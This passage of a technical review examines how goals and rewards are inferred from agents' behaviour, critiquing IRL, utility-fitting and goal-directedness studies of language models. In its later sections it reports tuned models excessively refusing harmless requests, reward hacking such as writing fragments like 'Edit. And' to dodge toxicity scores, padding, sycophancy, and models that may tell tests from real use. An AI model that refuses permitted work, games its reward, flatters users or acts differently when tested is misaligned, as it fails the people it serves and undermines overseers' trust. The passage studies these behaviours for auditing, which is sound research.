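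Several pairs of planner and reward fit the mouse's path to the cheese (up, up, right, right). The mouse could be rational, with a reward of 1 for the cheese. It could be anti-rational, with a reward of −1 for the cheese and a planner that seeks the lowest return. It could be indifferent, with a planner that produces these moves for every reward. Or it could be greedy, with a planner that considers only immediate reward and a reward of 1 for each of these moves.

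Most people would pick the rational mouse because it seems simplest. To test that intuition, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

1. A short program can turn any pair into its policy by feeding the reward to the planner. So no pair has a description much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
2. Another short program can turn the policy into the indifferent pair or the greedy pair. Both are therefore about as short as any pair can be.
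3. Flipping the sign of the reward and the direction of the planner takes very little code. The rational pair and its anti-rational twin are therefore about equally short.

"About" allows for a constant that depends on the programming language, and someone could design a contrived language in which the sensible pair can be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as flipping a sign, are short to write.

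They also conjecture, based on how people behave, that the sensible pair takes longer to describe than the degenerate ones. An accurate planner for a human would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A small maze-running network may have no such quirks, and "search for the cheese" could be among its shortest descriptions. Even then, it would only tie with the indifferent and greedy pairs, so choosing the simplest pair would still not single it out.

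The greedy pair moves the look-ahead from the planner to the reward, much as the potentials did in the corridor. Its reward is 1 for whatever the agent does, so if the agent searches deeply, the shortest program for computing that reward may have to contain the search. The pair therefore does not prove that look-ahead is never required. Whether a network plans depends on the computation it runs, not on where the observer draws the boundary between planner and reward.

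The harm this ambiguity does depends on the observer's purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that tries to serve a person's preferences, where confusing a reward with its negative would be disastrous. For predicting a trained model, a rational planner with the reward and an anti-rational planner with its negative work equally well, because they choose the same action in every situation. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when someone separates the reward from its planner, for example by giving the fitted reward to a better optimiser to forecast what a more capable model with the same goal would do.

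Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share such assumptions. An observer of a trained model can also consider how it was trained. Training that reinforces high-scoring behaviour makes a competent planner more likely than an anti-rational one, although the model may competently pursue something other than the training reward.

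### When the behavioural model is wrong

Most IRL methods assume that the agent plans optimally or noisily optimally, which real agents rarely do exactly. Skalse and Abate study how far an agent can depart from the standard behavioural models before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Some departures do little harm, but even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed outcomes of actions can make the inferred reward very wrong.

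Potential shaping shows why the discount factor is so delicate. Suppose that the agent discounts by γ while the observer assumes a slightly different value, *g*. The agent's true reward may contain a shaping term, which has no effect on its behaviour. A little algebra splits that term in two:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) = [*g*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)] + (γ − *g*)Φ(*s*′)

By the observer's calculation, the part in square brackets is harmless shaping. The rest is a genuine reward for entering *s*′, and the observer misses it. If γ is 0.9, *g* is 0.89 and the potential of *s*′ is 1,000, the missing reward is 10. The error has no upper limit because potentials can be arbitrarily large.

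Ordinary choices lead to the same problem. Suppose an agent passes up a prize worth 1 to reach another prize 50 steps further on. The distant prize must be worth at least 1.65 if the agent's discount factor is 0.99, and at least 13 if it is 0.95. Both discount factors are plausible, and an observer who assumes the wrong one misjudges the minimum by a factor of nearly eight.

An observer's mistakes about the environment also lead to false conclusions about preferences. If the observer's map is missing a wall, a mouse that walks around the wall will seem to like the cells along its detour. A language model that avoids a broken tool will seem to dislike the tool if the observer thinks it works.

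Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them. One could also try to learn the planner from data, but learning it and the reward from the same behaviour is subject to the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### A known goal with unknown beliefs

Predicting an agent's behaviour can be difficult even for an observer who knows what the agent wants. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent maximises a utility the observer can measure, and that the observer sees how every possible decision turns out in the training environment. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions there are correct. Someone then changes the environment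 by fixing one or more variables at set values.

Their theorem states that the observer can rule out a decision in the changed environment if and only if some single alternative does better under every world model that fits the training data. Otherwise, for each alternative, there are two world models that fit the data equally well but differ on whether that alternative beats the decision. The agent could hold either model, and its behaviour in training would not show which.

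Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe, and a patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1. The AI is about to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at level 1. For each type, the table lists the result of treatment 0, then the result of treatment 1, under two possible world models.

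| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Results in training (both models) | First model, pressure fixed at 1 | Second model, pressure fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad, good | bad, good | bad, good |
| 2 | 0 | bad, good | bad, bad | good, bad |
| 3 | 0 | good, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
| 4 | 1 | good, good | good, good | good, good |
| 5 | 0 | bad, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
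| Share of good results | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in training. But with the second drug, an AI that holds the first model chooses treatment 1, and an AI that holds the second model chooses treatment 0.

The theorem uses this to bound each treatment's advantage over the other. Only the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at level 1 provide evidence about the new situation. Treatment 1 works for all of them (40% of all patients), and treatment 0 works for half of them (20%). The other 60% of patients could respond in any way. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of that 60% while treatment 0 succeeds, so its advantage is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, its advantage is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other's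 advantage were above zero even in the worst case, so here both remain possible.

The bounds can be more useful when the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose that in training, 90% of patients were at level 1, treatment 1 worked for level-1 patients who made up 80% of all patients, and treatment 0 worked for level-1 patients who made up 10%. Treatment 1's advantage would then be at least 0.8 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

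Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. If the AI's beliefs are only approximately correct, within 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, Bellot and colleagues calculate worst cases of −0.55 and −0.88. They also consider an AI that has adopted a proxy for the intended utility. If the proxy registers success in at least 90% of the cases where the real result is good, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to the intended utility, the bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the behaviour in training provides no information.

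The bounds also fall to −1 if the AI learns that something about a variable has changed but the nature of the change is left completely open. This is a problem for extrapolating from a test to real use, because a model might detect that the two differ without the observer knowing what it infers from the difference.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Watching the agent in more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity about its goals. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two kinds of ambiguity. One is harmless, because adding a constant to the reward or rescaling it doesn't change what the agent prefers. An observer can resolve the other by seeing optimal behaviour in a set of environments that covers every possible way for actions to lead to states. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues (2021) show that combining environments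 also reduces the ambiguity for a noisily optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state and the action.

Counting equations shows why this can work. In the maximum-entropy model, if actions have predictable results, each action in each state gives the observer one equation:

log π(*a*|*s*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*)

With N states and K actions, there are NK equations and NK + N unknowns, made up of NK rewards and N values. The N extra unknowns correspond to the freedom to choose a potential. Watching an agent with the same reward in a second environment adds NK equations but only N unknown values, so with two or more actions there are at least as many equations as unknowns. If the environments differ enough to make the equations independent, they determine the reward, up to an added constant in a task that never ends. Watching the agent under a second discount factor works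 in the same way. In the corridor, if γ were reduced to 0, an agent with reward R would be indifferent in cell 0, while an agent with R′ would still go right.

The argument assumes that the reward for an action stays the same when the action leads somewhere new. If the reward can also depend on the next state, only a different discount factor can reveal potential shaping, however else the environment changes. Adding environments also can't distinguish a rational pair from its anti-rational counterpart, because the two behave identically in every environment. It does help when the agent's beliefs are unknown, as Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds tighten when an agent is grounded in several environments.

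### Whether a language model meets the assumptions

A language model's policy is easier to determine than an animal's, because anyone with access to the model's weights can compute the exact probability of every token, whereas researchers have to estimate an animal's policy from a limited number of choices. The model's environment is also fully known when it only writes text.

But that environment has no alternative version to compare it with, because choosing "blue" always appends "blue". The state is also the whole sequence of tokens so far, so no two routes lead to the same state. Adding up the token equations over a complete response cancels every value except that of the prompt. This fixes the response's total reward up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that reward is divided among its tokens. The division matters for questions about planning because it determines whether an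 early token is worth choosing in itself or for what it leads to. With models that use tools, an experimenter can vary where an action leads, for example by making the same command succeed in one test and fail in another.

The assumption that the reward stays the same is harder to defend. A prompt both describes the situation and instructs the model, so a new prompt may change the model's goal along with its environment. An observer also can't adjust the discount factor of a finished model. A developer could train two models with different discount factors, but the two might acquire different goals.

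Identifying the goal also requires the agent to behave optimally, perhaps with some noise, in each new environment. A model with fixed weights has not trained in a newly invented environment. If it does something unexpected there, it may have a different goal from the one the observer supposed, a false belief about the environment, or too little skill. Further training there would improve its beliefs and skill, but it could also change its goal.

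So the identification results do not justify treating a reward fitted to a language model as the model's one true goal. Ruling out a particular goal is much easier. As with the mouse and the moved cheese, a single well-chosen change to the situation can count heavily against one reward, even though countless others still fit.

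## Rewards recovered from language models

The clearest test of reward recovery is to tune a language model on a known reward, fit a reward to the model's behaviour without using the known one, and check whether the two match. Three studies have done this, on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

| Study | Models | Known reward | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million and 410 million parameters | A toxicity classifier | 84.15% and 88.52% accuracy at separating toxic from non-toxic sentences |
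| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters | A toxicity classifier, plus a helpfulness model for two of the seven | 75% and 77% accuracy at telling tuned from base responses, for the 1-billion and 8-billion Llama models |
| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Llama-2-7B | Five reward models | Rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known reward |

### A reward for avoiding toxic text

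Joselowitz and colleagues tuned their two models to avoid toxic text, such as insults and slurs. They fitted the reward's linear layer to 1,500 sentences from a public collection of comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and tested it on another 500. They used these comments in place of the models' own outputs, a setup they describe as learning from "perfect demonstrations". The abstract gives the accuracy as "up to 85%", a little below the higher of the two headline figures. Error rates in an appendix imply accuracies of about 75% for the smaller model and 85% for the larger.

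These accuracies may have little to do with the tuning. Training a linear layer on labelled comments produces a toxicity classifier even without a tuned model. In the study, tuning cut the small model's rate of toxic continuations from 12.4% to 6.7%, but the large model's rate only fell from 23.7% to 22.2%. If the fitted reward came from the change in behaviour, the small model should have given the better reward, but the large model did.

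On the test sentences, the large model's recovered reward and the true reward model agreed 72.0% of the time. In 14.6% of cases only the recovered reward was right, and in the other 13.4% only the true one was. Since the recovered reward was 85% accurate, the true reward model was about 83% accurate. Two classifiers with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree about 73% of the time (0.85 × 0.83 + 0.15 × 0.17), so the recovered reward shares no more of the true reward's mistakes than chance would produce. An auditor would care most about those mistakes, because a tuned model can exploit them to earn a high score for bad text.

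Single sentences show the difference too. When Joselowitz and colleagues deleted the insult from one angry comment, the true reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, while the reward recovered from the small model rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

Joselowitz and colleagues also ran the procedure after a failed round of RLHF, which had left the models' toxicity almost unchanged. The reward recovered from the small model classified every test sentence as non-toxic, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test. The large model's reward identified only 18% of the toxic sentences, for an accuracy of about 58%. These results are reasonable, since the tuning had left hardly any change to explain. They suggest using such failures to diagnose bad RLHF, but comparing the toxicity of the outputs before and after tuning, as they do in their appendix, reveals the same problem with much less work.

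The fit also demonstrated non-identifiability on a small scale. Each of the 60 training passes produced a slightly different reward. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well but assigned very different values. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, and others gave non-toxic sentences large bonuses. All 60 rewards come from one run on one dataset, so it is hard to accept Joselowitz and colleagues' view that this variety is a strength because each reward might reflect a different human preference. Adding a constant to every score can turn penalties into bonuses without changing which of two responses scores higher, so the values don't measure how strongly the tuned model avoids toxicity.

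A better test would use the unsorted outputs of the tuned and base models. It would also compare the recovered reward with a baseline, such as an ordinary toxicity classifier trained on the same activations. If the baseline matched the known reward equally well, the inverse step would have added nothing.

### Does a narrower distribution mean less ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues used unsorted outputs, each about 20 tokens long. They measured how often the fitted reward picked out the tuned response in each pair, where guessing would succeed half the time. On toxicity, accuracy was 75% with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% with the 8-billion-parameter one. On helpfulness, it was 72.5% and 72.9%, respectively.

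Even 75% accuracy is more than toxicity alone might explain. The base models gave toxic continuations to between 12% and 26% of a set of high-risk prompts. A judge who could only spot plainly toxic text would identify the tuned response in at most 26% of pairs and guess correctly on half of the rest, for an overall accuracy of at most 63%. The fitted reward must therefore draw on finer degrees of rudeness or on other changes that the tuning caused. Detecting other changes would be useful to an auditor, but the auditor could not tell what they were from a weighted sum of two thousand activations.

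The Brier score averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and the actual outcome. That difference is at least 0.25 when a prediction is wrong, so a reward that is wrong on 25% of pairs can't score below 0.06. Bou and colleagues report 0.053, which under the usual definitions cannot describe the same predictions as the 25% error rate.

Bou and colleagues' main claim is about uncertainty, which they measure by the log-determinant of the distribution over rewards, here the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it was −196 after fitting in a single round and −897 after five rounds of updating, with nearly the same accuracy (76.0% and 75.2%). They conclude that the rounds made the reward more identifiable, and they propose that auditors treat any widening of the distribution as a sign of conflicting data.

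But the distribution narrows whatever the data are. With a bell-curve prior and the Bradley–Terry likelihood, the best-fitting width σ of each weight's curve satisfies

1/σ²(new) = 1/σ²(old) + α² Σ E[*p*(1 − *p*)] *d*²

where the sum runs over the pairs in the round, *p* is the predicted probability that the tuned response wins, *d* is the difference between the two responses on that weight's feature, and E averages over the current distribution of rewards. No term in the sum can be negative, so σ can only shrink, apart from small errors in the optimisation. Suppose someone shuffled the data, so that a coin flip decided which response in each pair counted as tuned. The weights would then stay near zero and *p* near 0.5, where *p*(1 − *p*) is largest. The curves would narrow at least as readily, although there would be no preference to find.

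The comparison between one round and five is also misleading. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive in one batch or in five. If both runs used the same pairs, the drop from −196 to −897 must come from the approximation or from the extra optimisation in running five rounds of 3,000 steps each. If the single-round run used fewer pairs, the drop reflects the larger amount of data in the five-round run.

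The drop is also small per weight. This Llama model has 2,048 activations per token, so the reward has 2,048 weights. Spread evenly over them, a fall of 701 means that each weight's standard deviation shrank by about 16%. Bou and colleagues cite the larger model's lower log-determinant, −1,285, as evidence that larger models have more identifiable rewards. But that model's reward has 4,096 weights, so its distribution is less tight per weight, at −0.31 against −0.44 for the smaller model.

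More data helps to estimate weights that the pairs can in principle determine, but it can't separate the weights of features that always occur together, like the cheese and the corner. Repeating the fit with different priors, some favouring one feature and some the other, is a way to check for this problem. If the results still differ however much data is used, the ambiguity is structural and not due to a shortage of data.

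The most convincing evidence in this study comes from retraining. Bou and colleagues tuned the base model afresh on the average of their fitted rewards. With the reward from round one, the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward, which is known as reward hacking. It avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text and became less toxic at about the same rate as a model tuned on the true reward. Tuning pushes a model towards whatever text scores highest, including text that neither original model would write, so it exposes errors that a test on ordinary pairs would miss. The later rewards passed this test, which is a good reason to trust them as substitutes for the true reward in this setting, though other rewards might have passed too.

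Bou and colleagues also use the variance of the fitted reward to flag unfamiliar text for auditors. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether the variance could pick out the resulting responses. It did so with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.56 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen response to an altered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen response to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The variance is therefore useful for detecting unfamiliar text, but it may not indicate anything about goals. For a weighted sum of features φⱼ, the variance is Σσⱼ²φⱼ², which measures how far a response lies from the average one. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a standard measure of distance from the training data, which is roughly what the formula would lead one to expect.

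### Five known reward models

Beigi and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They tuned Llama-2-7B separately on five different reward models, fitted a reward network to 50,000 contrasting sets of responses, and compared its scores with those of the reward model used in training. In their introduction they claim a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, but their detailed results show a rank correlation of 0.89 for only one of the five, and 0.81 for the weakest. Given two responses, the recovered and true rewards scored the same one higher 84% to 88% of the time. The top tenth of responses under each reward overlapped by 89% to 93%.

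These numbers are consistent with the theorems about ambiguity, because each model was tuned in one stage on a single whole-response reward. In that case, the log-ratio reveals the reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. Developers of commercial models usually combine several stages with different objectives. The log-ratio between such a model and its base would mix all these objectives with any failures of the optimisation, and there might be no single true reward to compare it with.

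Comparing each recovered reward with the other four reward models would also help, because reward models trained on human preferences probably give high scores to many of the same responses. If a reward recovered from a model tuned for safety correlated at 0.8 with a reward for general helpfulness, a correlation of 0.86 with the safety reward would be less impressive.

Beigi and colleagues also tuned fresh copies of the base model on the recovered rewards and asked GPT-4 to compare their outputs with those of the original tuned models. The new models won 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 favoured neither. In a separate comparison, simple imitation of the tuned model's outputs won 38.5%, contrastive IRL won 48.1%, and DPO, which treated each tuned response as preferred to a base response, won 49.6%. DPO copied the behaviour slightly better than contrastive IRL without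 producing a separate reward network, so a close copy doesn't prove that an explicit reward correctly describes the original model.

### Features of the recovered reward

To break the recovered reward down into features, Beigi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the reward network's final score. Because the last step is linear, the score becomes a sum over features:

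R(*x*, *y*) ≈ Σ ωᵢ*f*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) + constant

Here *f*ᵢ is how active feature *i* is on a prompt and response, and ωᵢ is a fixed weight. To find features linked to reward hacking, they take a few hundred responses known to be hacked and compute each feature's average contribution ωᵢ*f*ᵢ. They then subtract the feature's usual contribution and divide by its usual standard deviation. Features that raise the reward and score above 2 count as suspicious.

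For models that padded their answers, this procedure flagged 22 features, which GPT-4o's summaries grouped under headings such as restatement and unnecessary caveats. For models that refused too much, it flagged 19, including refusal templates and hedging. The flagged features' total contribution was then used to detect hacked responses, with an AUROC of 0.91 on an artificial form of reward hacking, 0.88 on padding and 0.86 on excessive refusal. Simple rules scored between 0.58 and 0.79, and the training reward scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

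The comparison favours the new detector because its features were chosen using labelled examples of hacking, while the length-based rule needs none. A classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less useful against unexpected forms of hacking because it needs such examples. The same limitation applies when an auditor is looking for a hidden goal.

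The autoencoder finds these features in the reward network, which the observers trained themselves, and not in the tuned language model's activations. A feature for unnecessary caveats therefore shows that caveats help to distinguish the two models' texts, but not that the tuned model represents caveats as a goal. The observers would find the same features if they replaced the tuned model with a lookup table that gave the same responses.

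The features can still be useful, because they track the unwanted behaviour closely enough to help reduce it through training. Penalising the suspicious features and tuning the model again cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

### Utilities fitted to stated choices

One can also ask a single model what it prefers, without comparing it to another model. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gives a model choices across diverse scenarios and checks whether one utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome, can explain its answers. The paper reports that more capable models make more coherent choices. It describes these patterns as emergent value systems and argues that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

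Unlike a log-ratio reward, a utility of this kind can fail to fit a model's choices. If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of scores will reproduce its choices. With three options, random choices avoid such a loop three times out of four. Ten options make 45 pairs, and random choices would fit a single ranking only about once in ten million times. So when a model's choices over many options are nearly free of loops, something systematic is producing them.

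Choices can be coherent without reflecting a set of values. A program that always picked the option whose description came first in the alphabet would be perfectly coherent, but its ranking could change if someone reworded the options, for instance by changing "saving ten lives" to "preventing ten deaths". Similarly, a language model might rank outcomes coherently under each of two wordings, but the two rankings might differ. The fitted utility would then describe the model's response to the wording. A fair test fits the utility to choices under one wording and uses it to predict choices under another, with the order of the options also shuffled.

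Even stable answers would not show that a model's stated preferences guide its actions. Language models learn from text that contains a great deal about what people prefer, so a model can rank outcomes sensibly because it has learned how people rank them. To show that the ranking guides the model's actions, an experimenter would have to let the model act and see whether it gives up something else to get the outcomes it ranked highly. *Utility Engineering* works with stated preferences, so its utilities are good hypotheses to test in such an experiment.

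### How models trade honesty against kindness

A narrower approach starts with a theory of which goals are involved. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In their task, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The expert's honest opinion is, say, one star out of five. The language model picks what the expert would say from four descriptions and their negations. People typically choose "not amazing" for a bad cake.

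The theory gives each possible remark *u* a utility with three parts:

U(*u*) = ω_inf U_inf(*u*) + ω_soc U_soc(*u*) + ω_pre U_pre(*u*)

The informational part is higher when the listener can work out the true rating. The social part is higher when the remark leads the listener to infer a higher rating. The presentational part is higher when the listener would infer that the speaker has a particular balance φ between honesty and kindness, where φ = 1 is all honesty and φ = 0 is all kindness. The speaker picks each remark with probability proportional to exp(αU). Murthy and colleagues use Bayesian inference to estimate φ, α and the three weights from a model's choices. Their method assumes the same noisy optimality as IRL, with a reward built from three parts chosen by the researchers.

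Giving a model instructions provides a rough check on the inferred goals, because the experimenter then knows something about the real one. Murthy and colleagues told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. As expected, the instruction to be informative raised φ and the informational weight. The instruction to make the listener feel good lowered both sharply, but it mainly raised the presentational weight, where one might have expected the social weight to rise most. Murthy and colleagues suggest that wanting to appear kind, with little weight on either information or actual kindness, is a signature of sycophancy. Alternatively, the data may not easily separate the social and presentational weights, since a speaker who wants to seem kind and one who wants to be kind would often pick the same remark. Murthy and colleagues also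 caution that the parameters of such a complex speaker model may be hard to infer robustly.

The fit had a mean squared error of 0.03 on held-out choices, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn parameter values. This shows that the fitted weights carry information about the models' behaviour, but not whether the three goals describe that behaviour better than a simpler rule, such as picking the remark that best matches the number of stars.

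Models with a small reasoning budget leaned more towards honesty than those without one, by about 0.23 on the φ scale, and a larger budget made no further difference. But for Google and OpenAI, the versions with and without reasoning were different models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4o, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap.

Murthy and colleagues tuned two open models, a Qwen and a Llama of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, on two datasets with two algorithms, and measured the weights during training. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or the algorithm, and the two models' profiles did not converge. These results matter for every method that compares a tuned model with its base, because a reward fitted to the difference between the two policies leaves out whatever they share.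 If much of a model's balance between honesty and kindness predates tuning, even a perfect reconstruction of the tuning reward would miss it.

Murthy and colleagues concede that people have other goals in conversation, and that these three may not be the best set for describing a language model. Their method would still assign three weights, a φ and an α to a language model with some unrelated purpose, and only a poor fit would suggest that something was missing.

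### One score for a whole response

None of these studies can reveal planning, because each treats the model as taking a single action, with no later action to prepare for. Bou and colleagues treat the prompt as the only state and the complete response as one action, to avoid assumptions about longer sequences that single-turn tasks rarely need. The rewards recovered by Joselowitz and colleagues and by Beigi and colleagues each assign one number to a finished response. In the choice experiments, the action is one selection from a list.

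All three reward-recovery methods would assign the same reward to two models that write letters of complaint, if the models' probabilities matched for every possible letter. This would be true even if one model represented the letter's closing demand before writing the first word, and this representation shaped the sentences leading up to the demand, while the other had memorised a good next word for every possible beginning.

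Inverse reinforcement learning can handle longer sequences of actions. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) recovers rewards from expert demonstrations in mazes, simulated robots and phone apps. A language model writes candidate rewards as short Python programs that score each state, and an evolutionary search keeps the programs that best separate the expert's states from others. On four robot tasks, agents trained on the rewards that GPT-4o wrote earned between 77% and 97% as much as agents trained on the true reward. Here the language model observes another agent, but the same approach could be applied to a language model that uses tools, with its commands as the actions and the resulting files or web pages as the states.

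Such a program would be far easier to read than a row of two thousand weights, and it might show which intermediate results the agent works towards, but it would be a poor guide to how far ahead the agent looks. When a recovered reward trains new agents badly, Sapora and colleagues have the language model rewrite it so that the score rises steadily along the expert's path. With a reward of that shape, as in the corridor, an agent only needs to look one step ahead.

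## Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

IRL looks for the reward that best fits an agent's behaviour, and some reward always fits. But describing the agent as pursuing a goal might predict its behaviour very well or hardly better than chance. Several research groups have tried to measure how well such descriptions predict behaviour.

### The intentional stance

Most of this work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between ways of predicting what a system will do. Under the physical stance, an observer predicts the system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Under the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what best serves its desires, given its beliefs. Dennett argued that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour.

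*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't explain it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network plays well even without the program's usual search through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and useful. Orseau and colleagues consider this network entirely reactive, so on their account the intentional stance can be useful even for a system that doesn't plan.

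### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's criterion into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose which of the system's outputs count as decisions, and pick a candidate utility function U that scores the outcomes.
2. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does.
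3. Score each of these policies by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's actual choices, and keep the best score.
4. Subtract the score of a predictor that guesses uniformly at random.

Step 2 allows for every level of competence, so an agent need not be optimal to count as goal-directed. In tasks like the mazes, the policies in step 2 have the same form as in maximum-entropy IRL, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ). Here β measures how rational the agent is (it is unrelated to the β in RLHF). At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal one. With K options at each step, the score is

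MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(*a*|*s*) − log(1/K))]

where the expectation is over the agent's own behaviour and the sum runs over its decisions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The candidate utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy with that average also picks the cheese 80% of the time. This requires exp(β)/(exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8, which gives exp(2β) = 4 and β = log 2. The policy's predictive score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, and a coin flip scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its predictive score is 0 and its MEG is 0.69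 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.19 nats, one choice is weak evidence, multiplying the odds by about 1.2, but 20 choices typically multiply them by nearly 50.

For longer tasks, an algorithm searches for the best β. It raises β when the agent earns more utility than the current policy predicts, and lowers it when the agent earns less. Each round repeats the backward pass of maximum-entropy IRL, in which the observer, not the agent, looks ahead.

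### Properties of the score

Adding a constant to U or multiplying it by any nonzero number leaves MEG unchanged. Plugging U straight into the maximum-entropy IRL formula would lose this property. For example, doubling the utilities would raise a perfect mouse's predictive score from −0.13 to −0.018. MEG avoids this because β adjusts to compensate.

Multiplying by −1 also leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable, since consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent pursuit. They note that the score could be made negative for agents that do worse than chance.

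The score is never negative. It is 0 for an agent that acts at random and for any utility the agent cannot influence. Its maximum is the sum of log K over all decisions, which an agent reaches if its policy is the only optimal one. This maximum grows with the number of decisions, so raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

When the goal is unknown, the observer takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as every function of whether the mouse gets the cheese. For larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with β. If the search gets stuck, the result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

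Suppose an agent's decisions affect next week only through their effect on tomorrow. For the unknown-goal version, MacDermott and colleagues prove that the best utility function over tomorrow's outcomes then scores at least as high as the best one over next week's. They see this as an advantage, because an observer need not look far into the future to find evidence of goal-directedness. It is a drawback for detecting long-range aims, because a goal for tomorrow will predict the behaviour at least as well as the distant goal it serves.

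### What happened in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4 by 10 grid called CliffWorld. The agent starts in the top-left square and earns 10 in a goal square at the top right. It loses 10 on the cliff squares between them and loses 1 on every other square. Wind sometimes pushes it an extra square upwards. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region and measured optimal agents. In a second, they measured agents that acted at random part of the time.

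| Agent | Score for the true reward | Best score found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random | 0.003 | 0.10 |

A larger goal region lowers the score for the true reward, apart from a small rise at the end. More policies succeed when the goal is easy to reach, so success provides less evidence. The best score for any reward stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its route better than the true reward does. In the first row, the best score the search found was 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, so the search evidently missed the best reward.

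The agent that acts randomly 10% of the time otherwise follows the true reward, yet the true reward scores only 2.4, while a fitted one scores 26.1. A likely explanation is that MEG's policies make mistakes less often when they would lose more reward, whereas this agent is as likely to act randomly beside the cliff as elsewhere. Whatever the cause, the reward that best predicts an agent's behaviour may be quite different from the one that produced it.

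### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random choice. Orseau and colleagues compare it with a more demanding alternative, a device that reacts to its inputs according to a fixed rule. They give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each, then use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities on the observed moves.

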